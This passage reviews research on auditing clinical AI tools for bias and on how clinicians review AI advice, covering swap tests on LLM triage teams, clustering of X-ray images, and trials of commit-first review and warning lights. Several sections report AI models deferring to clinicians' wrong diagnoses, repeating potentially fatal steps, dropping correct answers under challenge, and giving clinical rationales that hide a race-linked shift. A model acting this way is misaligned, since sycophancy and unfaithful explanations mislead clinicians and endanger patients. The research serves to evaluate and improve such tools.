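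The researchers used CLIP, a general model trained on everyday pictures and captions, to turn each image into an embedding (a list of numbers). They shortened each list and added the heart model's own prediction for that image. They then used a clustering method called a Gaussian mixture model to find 15 groups of similar lists in one set of images, and assigned the test images to those groups. This did not require knowing which patients had an enlarged heart, so a hospital could sort new patients the same way before their diagnoses were certain.

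| | Recorded categories | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from the rest | 6 | 7 |

The highest accuracy among the clustered groups was 0.90 according to the paper's abstract and 0.92 according to its results section. The lowest sensitivity, 0.10, was in a group that contained many men with a high body mass index. The model missed nine out of ten enlarged hearts in that group, yet its accuracy there was 0.89.

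Part of the wider range comes from the method. The software used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so it could group together images that the model had scored highly. The model flags nearly everyone in such a group, so its sensitivity there must be high and its specificity low. This happened in the group with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so that sensitivity does not show that the model serves those patients especially well. The low sensitivity among the heavier men is more informative, because the researchers could connect it with a characteristic of the patients.

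They could not always do so. To describe each group, they checked which recorded details were unusually common in it. The direction of the X-ray beam and tubes or other devices explained more than sex or race did. One group with poor results contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But another group, in which the model found only 22% of enlarged hearts, had no strong link to any recorded detail. Two other groups had similar descriptions, but their sensitivities differed by 24 percentage points.

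A clinician cannot watch for a kind of patient that nobody can describe, but software can still assign each new X-ray to a group and send those from a group the tool serves badly to a specialist, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest. An expert can also look through that group's images for a shared feature that the records omit.

The groups found also depend on the tools used to find them. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, they found different groups, including one of older patients in whom sensitivity was 0.17. A hospital that tries this method should still test the groups it named in advance, and should confirm any gap on new patients before acting on it.

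## Changing one patient detail and running the case again

If a tool reads text, as language models do, a hospital can run a swap test on a few hundred old cases within days, while a group test often takes months. The tester changes one medically irrelevant detail in each case, runs both versions several times, and counts how often the tool's decision changes and in which direction. The tester doesn't need to know the correct decision, because an irrelevant detail should not affect what the tool decides. But without the correct decision, the test cannot show which of two different decisions was right.

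### One patient in two versions

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the full record of one such pair. A 47-year-old man came to an emergency department with a fever two days after a procedure. He had a history of sudden cardiac arrest, but no cough, pain or other symptom that pointed to a cause. The two versions of the text were identical except that one called him "a 47-year-old White male" and the other "a 47-year-old Black male".

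The tool had to choose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (least urgent). The tool consisted of five copies of Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba. Each copy answered alone, then twice read the other four answers and revised its own. A last call to the same model combined the five answers into one decision.

| | White version | Black version |
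|---|---|---|
| Five separate first answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| After one round of discussion | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| After two rounds | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Final decision | 3 | 2 |

A clinician who reviewed either version alone would see unanimous advice and a defensible level, and would have to compare the two to see that the Black patient would go ahead of the White one.

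This pair alone does not prove that race made the difference. Three of the ten first answers were level 2, and if race had no effect, there would still be a one in six chance of all three falling in the same version. The copies' unanimity after discussion is not further evidence, because by then each had been shown the others' answers.

### Separating the detail from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different decisions for identical text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases, unchanged, through a clinical model ten times each. Its yes-or-no decisions differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

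If a race swap changes 9% of decisions and rerunning the same text also changes 9%, the tester has found no evidence of bias. But that result doesn't show that the tool is fair either, for a reason that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive for yes-or-no decisions:

expected share of changed decisions = average chance rate of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model sends a patient to intensive care in 50% of runs when the patient is labeled "White" and in 60% when the same patient is labeled "Black". Two runs of the White version will give different decisions 50% of the time, and two runs of the Black version 48% of the time, an average of 49%. One run of each version will give different decisions 50% of the time. Changing the label therefore raises the share of differing decisions by only one percentage point, although it raises the rate of intensive care by ten.

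The direction of the changes shows the effect much more clearly. In 100 such pairs, the AI would send only the Black version to intensive care about 30 times and only the White version about 20 times. Without an effect, the changes should split evenly. If a swap changes the triage level of 29 different patients, and the Black version is rated more urgent for 23 of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 400 tests. One run of each version is enough for this count, but the tester needs repeated runs to draw conclusions about a particular patient. The count can miss effects that go in opposite directions and cancel out.

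Testers can reduce the randomness but not always remove it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues switched off the random element, three of the four models they ran on their own machines stopped changing their decisions, but one on a vendor's servers did not. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the chance differences in their main model. Some models are too unstable to test. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, dropped one of their ten models because it gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of cases.

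### Choosing which details to change

A changed decision is a fault only if the detail should not matter. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman may mean an ectopic pregnancy, so a tool that ignored her sex would be dangerous. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of sex bias in triage, excluded obstetric cases and left 22 other sex-linked cases unpaired. Age matters even more often. In child triage, Aljohani and colleagues treat race, language, insurance, income and housing as details that should not change the triage level unless they alter the clinical picture. A recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance call or worries about safety at home might properly change it. Before the test, clinicians should write down which details may affect which decisions, and in which direction. Otherwise, they will be tempted to justify whatever the tool does.

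To see the effect of insurance itself, the tester also has to compare the insured and uninsured versions of a case with each other. Aljohani and colleagues instead compared each case with one extra line about the patient against the same case without it. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed the triage level of about 20% of children when the line said they had commercial insurance, and of about 20% when it said they had none. Much of this change may come from adding any line at all, but the direction of the changes differed. The model lowered the urgency of 18% of children and raised it for 1% when the line said they were insured, compared with 14% and 5% when it said they were uninsured.

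The edited case must also make sense. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) placed phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before exam questions, and 20.3% of answers changed. When their software found no age in the usual place, it inserted 45, so a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old. Some answers may therefore have changed because the text was confusing rather than because of bias.

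A tool can pass this test because the case already contains the answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a pilot in which the text included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models copied that score every time, so changing the patient's race could not affect their rating. A tool may also pass because it ignores any change to the case. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues added facts that should change the decision. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on triage cases, moved every child to a more urgent level when the text said the child was having a seizure.

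Real notes seldom state a patient's race, but a name, address or insurance type may suggest it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such indirect signals in emergency triage, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form. Names are hard to test because they also hint at age, class and region. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it nearly vanished when the other groups were compared with Todd Walsh instead. A test with one name per group could therefore have reported a group bias that came from a single name.

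Images are harder to test because they contain no word to replace. Purkayastha and colleagues cite earlier research on software that recognises race in medical images, but the cues may be spread across the whole picture. If a tester uses software to redraw an X-ray to look like one from another group, the redrawing may also alter the signs of disease. Darkening a photograph of a rash, for example, changes how visible its redness is, and redness is part of the evidence. The tester could not tell whether a new answer came from race or from the altered evidence. If the tool also receives age or sex as typed entries, the tester can swap those, but finding bias in how the tool reads the picture requires a group test.

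### Five models and four kinds of team

The fever case comes from a larger experiment in which Wang, Wang and Yang ran 120 real emergency cases from a research database through teams of AI models. Each team had five copies of one model, drawn from one of five open model families, and the researchers varied who could read whose answers. In one structure, each member read all the others. In a ring, each read two neighbours, and in a chain, each read only the member before. In the fourth, a central member read the other four, who read only the central member. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of model and structure three times.

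The gaps in the table are measured in triage levels. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, five in every 100 Black versions were rated one level more urgent than the White version of the same patient.

| | First answers changed by the race swap | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in final decisions | Gap after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
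| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

The share of first answers that changed, 6.2% to 10.6%, is within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found from chance alone in other models, so it proves little by itself. But in every model, the answers changed more often in one direction than the other. This evidence is a little weaker than the counts suggest, because each patient supplied 12 of the 1,440 comparisons per model, and Wang and colleagues report no significance tests. All five models are also older, and stronger ones may behave differently.

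The final decisions gave Black versions more urgent levels than White ones in all 20 combinations, and in 57 of the 60 separate runs. The other three runs showed no gap. Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent levels than White ones in nearly every combination. A team with one member from each model family had a smaller gap, 0.017, in the same direction.

Comparing accuracy would not have revealed any of this. For 60 of the cases, the researchers could check the decision against the triage level in the hospital's record. Every model's average error differed by no more than 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. The models more often rated patients as less urgent than the record did, so raising the urgency corrected some levels and made others too high.

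A team can average out its members' random errors, as developers often expect, but not a bias that every member shares. Suppose each of five members independently picks the more urgent level 60% of the time for the Black version of the case and 40% for the White version. If the team follows the majority, the figures become 68% and 32%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 37. If the members' figures are 20% and 10%, majority voting shrinks the gap from ten points to five. Real discussion is more complicated than a vote, but this may help explain why teamwork enlarged the gap in some combinations of model and team structure and reduced it in others. Each model had at least one structure in which the final gap was at least as large as in its first answers, and no structure reduced the gap for all five models.

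A separate test, using Qwen3 and the central-member structure, changed the patient's sex and found a gap that appeared only during discussion. In ten cases, the difference in imaging recommendations between the male and female versions shifted after the first round, always in favour of the male patient. The final decisions showed no sex gap in assigned care. The researchers chose these ten cases because the difference had shifted, so the finding is a lead for further tests.

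For Qwen3 and Mistral, the researchers repeated the test with every member reading all the others and asked each for written reasons. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. The 1,983 rationales behind those 62 pairs gave only clinical arguments and never mentioned race. Some of the pairs must have differed by chance, but the gap in these runs again favoured the Black version, so race probably influenced many of them, and a reviewer could not have seen this in the rationales.

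### Which corrections fail and which work

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the final step. In one test, they told it to ignore race and decide only on the clinical presentation. In another, they removed race from the case text it received. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination, and some gaps grew. In the fever case, the final step receives five answers of "2" for the Black version and five of "3" for the White one. Race has already affected these answers, so removing it from the case text doesn't remove its effect.

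They then warned every member and the final step about racial and other stereotypes and asked them to set such reasoning aside. The gap widened in 17 of the 20 combinations, and in Phi-4 it more than doubled. Wang and colleagues argue that correcting individual members cannot remove a disparity that comes from how the team combines their answers. This explains the result only in part, at best, because each model leaned the same way before it joined a team. The warning may also have drawn more attention to the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest, but have not tested, that training teaches models to respond with special care when a text states a patient's race.

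Prompt instructions worked no better in other studies. Aljohani and colleagues told the model not to use race, insurance or housing, but its answers still changed. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews found that asking models to reason step by step increased the share of changed decisions in four of five models and reduced all five models' agreement with the triage levels staff had assigned.

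Removing the detail before the first answer does work. When every team member received the text without race, the gap was zero because the two versions were then identical. Accuracy stayed within 0.04 levels of the original team's. In the triage audit, removing name, age and sex cut the share of changed decisions in Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its chance rate of 0.4%. Its agreement with staff fell slightly.

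Wang and colleagues prefer another remedy, a "diverse-perspective ensemble". Its five members each read a different version of the same case, in which the patient is White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race. They discuss the case as before, and the final step uses their answers and the race-free text. When every member could read all the others' answers, the last-round gap between the members reading the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original team's final gap. In the chain, the gap persisted in two models and widened in three, because members further along saw only one colleague's answer and the five views were never combined.

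These percentages measure how far the members came to agree, not how fairly the team treated patients. The team receives the same five versions whatever the patient's race, so its final decision cannot depend on the race label, even in the chain. Leaving race out achieves the same result with less work. Wang and colleagues see an advantage for the ensemble when a note still contains names or other proxies, but their experiment changed only the race label, so it did not test this.

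A hospital can't delete details that matter medically, such as age, but it can try training the model further. Further training reduced unwanted shifts in Aljohani's base model from 16% to 5% across all the added details. The hospital then has to repeat the swap test on the trained version.

### Swap tests that disagree

In 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much broader swap test in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they ran 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, through nine models, producing more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, a pattern that resembles what Wang and colleagues found. They also recommended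 advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

The triage audit of sex also found bias against a disadvantaged group. Across 9,346 pairs of cases, swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so about a third more often. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had the most changed decisions but only a slight bias, which was against men. A hospital that compared these three models only by their share of changed decisions would have misjudged their bias.

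Young and Matthews found almost no differences between patient groups when they tested pain treatment. They tried 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, no average pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a weaker correction favoured Black patients. The result for opioids is less certain, partly because more than half of the configurations tested on the clinician-written cases offered an opioid to nearly every White man, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often.

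The choice of model affected opioid recommendations far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Even two installations of the same model differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital should therefore test the exact installation its clinicians will use, including every step if it uses a team of models, because a result for the model alone may not apply.

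*ai assisted rheumatology triage changes referral framing* also found that race, income and language barriers had no detectable influence on referrals, but a dismissive phrase from the referring clinician lowered their urgency. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese models, found effects in different directions even within one model, which suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. Differences between models, tasks and wording could all contribute to these disagreements. If a model shows no bias on pain cases, a hospital cannot infer that it will treat patients equally in triage.

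### Whether more urgent care can be a harm

Someone might accept all of Wang's figures but see no problem, because a tool that rates Black patients as more urgent than White patients could be making up for an existing disparity. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which African American patients received less urgent triage levels than White patients and waited longer. The models also tended to underrate urgency, so some of the extra urgency brought Black patients closer to the triage level in the record.

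Wang and colleagues reply that care should depend on what patients need, and that this lean depends on a label instead. An emergency department has limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward makes another wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks and costs for the patients who get them. If a gap of 0.05 favored group B patients at the invented hospital, a net of about 100 of the 2,000 would move up one level each year, and others would wait longer.

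The reply is convincing about the harm to other patients, but it doesn't establish that the Black version received too much care. In the fever case, level 2 may have been correct for both men, in which case the error would be making the White patient wait. A swap test can't settle this without a clinical judgement of the case. It also can't show whether the extra urgency goes to Black patients whose needs staff underrate or to those who were already at the right level.

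The argument for compensation also holds only if the tool's bias stays helpful. The same kind of test found models that assigned women less urgent levels and recommended more imaging for richer patients, and a vendor's next update could reverse the racial bias. If a hospital knows that its staff underrate Black patients, it can measure the shortfall with a group test and correct it openly instead of relying on an accidental bias in the tool.

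## Reviewing a single case: order of reading, warnings and second opinions

A tool that has passed its tests will still give some wrong answers, and the clinician has to find them one patient at a time, usually within minutes. She can work through each case in six steps:

1. Check that the patient resembles those on whom the hospital tested the tool.
2. Check that the tool received the right data.
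3. Record a diagnosis where the tool cannot read it.
4. Look at the tool's output.
5. Test its claims about the patient against the record.
6. Decide, and note the reason.

Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure in trials, but nearly all the trials looked at random errors. Only one experiment described below, on how a tool words its advice, used deliberately biased outputs. Any claim that the other steps protect against bias rests on argument alone.

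### Checking the patient and the data

A tool can do well on average but badly on a recognisable kind of patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used the records of 6,928 past patients to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed its recommendations. On a scale combining survival with changes in the severity of illness, the model scored 2.97 points above the doctors who had treated these patients (95% confidence interval, 1.22 to 4.61).

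The model's advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, for whom it scored 2.98 points below the doctors. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. There was no such drop in patients who were simply sicker. The warning sign was a complicated combination of findings, which a clinician would have missed if she had only asked whether her patient was unusually ill.

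This check takes seconds if the screen lists the patient groups for which the tool works poorly, but far longer if the clinician has to search a test report. It fails when nobody has identified the group, as with the clusters of X-rays that had no recorded feature in common.

Checking the data means confirming that the scan belongs to this patient, the blood results are recent and no important field is blank. This should take less than a minute for one scan and a few results. A language model's input may include hundreds of pages of notes, more than anyone can check, so the clinician should start with the few facts that would change the diagnosis. She will still miss faults that don't appear on the screen, such as the wrong file format in the Toronto kidney trial.

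### Recording a diagnosis first

Commit-first review should stop the tool's answer from shaping the clinician's first impression. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's output. The AI made its ordinary mistakes, and the researchers added no bias to its output.

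| | AI output shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clear-cut" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Radiologists who committed first were less influenced by the AI, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If the figures for clear-cut findings held for other tools, committing first would improve accuracy only with a tool that was right less than two thirds of the time. The differences are small enough to be chance, so that threshold is only a rough guide. Still, committing first seems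 most useful where the tool is often wrong, as it may be for patients from a group it serves badly.

Committing first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

A trial with doctors produced a similar result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3.0-point difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points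 better with the AI first).

The overall scores don't show that physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient (p = 0.026). In the dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues, too, order had some effect on deference to the AI but little on final accuracy. These trials give a hospital no reason to expect that commit-first review alone will produce more correct diagnoses.

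Answering first adds a modest amount of time. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Everett's physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. At the invented hospital, where each clinician sees 200 patients a year, 92 seconds per patient adds up to about five hours a year for each clinician.

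A better argument for the step is that it preserves evidence. If a clinician records "probably myeloma" and the tool then reports 8% plasma cells, somebody can see the conflict and investigate it. If she sees the 8% first, she may never suspect myeloma. This could help with a biased tool that misses disease in group B, but only when the clinician suspects the disease herself.

### Keeping the recorded diagnosis from the tool

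In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to make its own analysis, but the physicians' answers seem to have influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The two groups of physicians therefore received different advice, so the trial did not compare order alone.

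Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect directly. They tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed the case without a clinician's input. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version was an expert list that included the correct diagnosis. The other left out the correct diagnosis and included some steps that could harm the patient.

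With the expert list, all 21 configurations named the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the list contained the answer. With the misleading list, they named it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that reviewers thought could lead to death, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the tested models differed so much that a hospital should test the one it uses.

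If a tool copies the doctor's diagnosis, their agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of cases and a tool in 80%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong disease one time in four. They will agree on the right answer in 48% of cases and on a wrong one in 2%, so a diagnosis they agree on has a 96% chance of being right. If the tool instead repeats what the doctor wrote, they always agree, and the diagnosis has only a 60% chance of being right.

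The clinician should therefore record her diagnosis in a field that the tool cannot read. If the tool reads the patient's notes, the hospital can run it before she writes her assessment and hide the result until she has finished. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion first when it tends to conform. This is compatible with commit-first review if the clinician records her own opinion before seeing the model's. The notes may still contain an earlier doctor's opinion, and removing every such hint would be difficult.

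Once both opinions are on record, the clinician can discuss the case with a language model, but its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. In a separate experiment, Lopez and colleagues challenged the diagnoses that models had given. GPT-4o always accepted a valid correction, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning versions gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted only about 27% of valid corrections.

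Admitting doubt can help. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, the three models they tested recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list, and they still benefited from the expert list.

### How the tool words its advice

Sivaraman and colleagues also tested three ways of presenting advice to 228 US critical care physicians. They chose six complicated sepsis cases of the kind on which their model performed poorly, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment in advance. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

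| | Optimal decisions by physicians | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three advice formats led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice, but giving a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than giving options to avoid. When a recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, for example with a little more or less fluid, and these treatments were often good. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case. So a clinician can adjust the AI's recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it whole.

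*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment with biased AI advice, whereas the sepsis model's errors were not deliberately linked to any patient group. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

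Direct recommendations did best in the sepsis trial and worst in this one, perhaps because the available choices differed. A doctor can adjust a dose of fluid, but someone choosing between an ambulance and the police can only follow the advice or reject it. Many diagnostic outputs are also yes-or-no, so a hospital has some reason to prefer a tool that describes a finding ("shadow in the left lung") over one that recommends an action. However, sending emergency help is not diagnosis, and a description cannot help when the tool's bias is a failure to flag anything.

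### Testing claims, and a traffic light to direct attention

A clinician can check some of the tool's claims with a glance at the record. One of Everett's physicians noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). The AI corrected itself when the physician pointed this out. Checking a single claim might take ten seconds, but a language model can easily make 20 claims about a patient, so a busy clinician will skip some and may miss an error.

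A warning signal could show her which cases need the most attention. Qazi's group tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial released in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

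The light's colour came from three language models, each of which rated its confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model family. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

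Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the group's first trial, though the two trials used different models and physicians. According to Syfrah, the leading diagnosis earns up to 18 points in the score, while each of the other items earns at most one. It is unclear which of the two cues helped, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The average also covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from greater trust in the sound recommendations.

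The errors in this trial were probably easier for the three models to catch than a tool's own mistakes would be. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the models were not especially likely to make the same ones. A tool's own mistakes often come from its training, and models trained on similar material may repeat them.

The light measures whether the models agree, not whether they are right, so a bias they share would turn it green. Suppose all three learned from records in which doctors had often overlooked melanoma on dark skin. If ChatGPT calls such a melanoma harmless, each may rate that answer as certain. The physician then sees a green light on a missed cancer, which could be worse than seeing no light.

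In the invented hospital, the number of the tool's misses that other models would flag depends on whether the models' errors are independent. The tool misses 50 diseased patients in group B each year. If two other models each also miss a quarter of such patients, but independently, at least one will disagree with the tool in about 47 of the 50 cases. If all three models miss the same patients, neither will disagree in any of them. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence, since all five model families in Wang's triage experiment leaned in the same direction. Before relying on such a light, the hospital should check how often green recommendations are wrong for each patient group.

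### Deciding and noting the reason

The clinician can give the reason for her decision in a single sentence, such as "Overrode count of 8%: repeat smear shows 13%." Writing it takes little time and makes her cite some evidence, but this doesn't work if she writes "clinical judgement" every time.

Reminding a clinician who is responsible might make her decide more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on licensed physicians in China. All used commit-first review, diagnosing each of ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam before seeing GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could then revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. The researchers assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group.

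| Group | Who was responsible for the diagnosis | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Full | The physician alone | 59.6% |
| Equal | The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | Reminders tied to disagreements between physician and AI | 71.7% |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval, 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every eight. Its physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better. Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference. The lower accuracy in the equal group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

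Liu and Wu suggest that reminders at the moment of disagreement encourage physicians to check more thoroughly, but they did not measure checking. Physicians in both the dynamic and equal groups revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, but the equal group ended up less accurate, so the number of revisions cannot explain the dynamic group's gain in accuracy. The groups were small, and the physicians knew which rules they were working under. Liu and Wu filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

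The researchers did not plant random errors or bias in GPT-5.2's advice. The design also has a gap that matters for bias, because the physician went straight to the next case after agreeing with the AI. Any diagnosis that both got wrong in the same way got no second look.

### Sending disagreements to a second reader

If the clinician has checked the record and still disagrees with the tool, a colleague can decide between them. The hospital should make this referral automatic, because the radiologists in Fogliato's study seldom asked for help after committing to an answer. The colleague should diagnose the case before seeing either opinion, and should not know which one came from the tool.

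Suppose clinicians at the invented hospital disagree with the tool on 8% of patients. A second reader who spends ten minutes on each of these patients will need about 133 hours a year. The hospital could save time by sending the second reader only disagreements about dangerous diseases, or those that a further test cannot settle.

The second reader should not assume that either the radiologist or the AI is usually right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a radiology service that had adopted an AI tool. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the results of later scans differed depending on which of them had reported the clot. A hospital should therefore count the two kinds of disagreement separately and see how each usually turns out.

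The number of referrals also depends on the radiologists. In the same study, female radiologists agreed more often than male radiologists with the AI when it detected a clot. Agreement between radiologists and the AI also rose over time, which could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the tool or that they had stopped questioning it. In the second case, a second reader would receive fewer cases when more needed review. The study observed ordinary practice without planting any bias, and it does not show how many diagnoses a second reader would correct.

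Second readers can do little about bias that the clinician and the tool share. If the invented hospital's doctors and tool miss the same 40 diseased patients in group B, the second reader never sees those patients and can catch at most ten of the 50 cases the tool missed.

### When the AI checks the clinician

The hospital can also reverse the roles, so that the clinician works as usual and the AI comments only when it finds a problem. AI Consult, used by Penda Health's network of clinics in and around Nairobi, works this way. It reads the notes as staff type them and shows a green, yellow or red light. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound,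 and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 clinics and reported the results in July 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the usual records system with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

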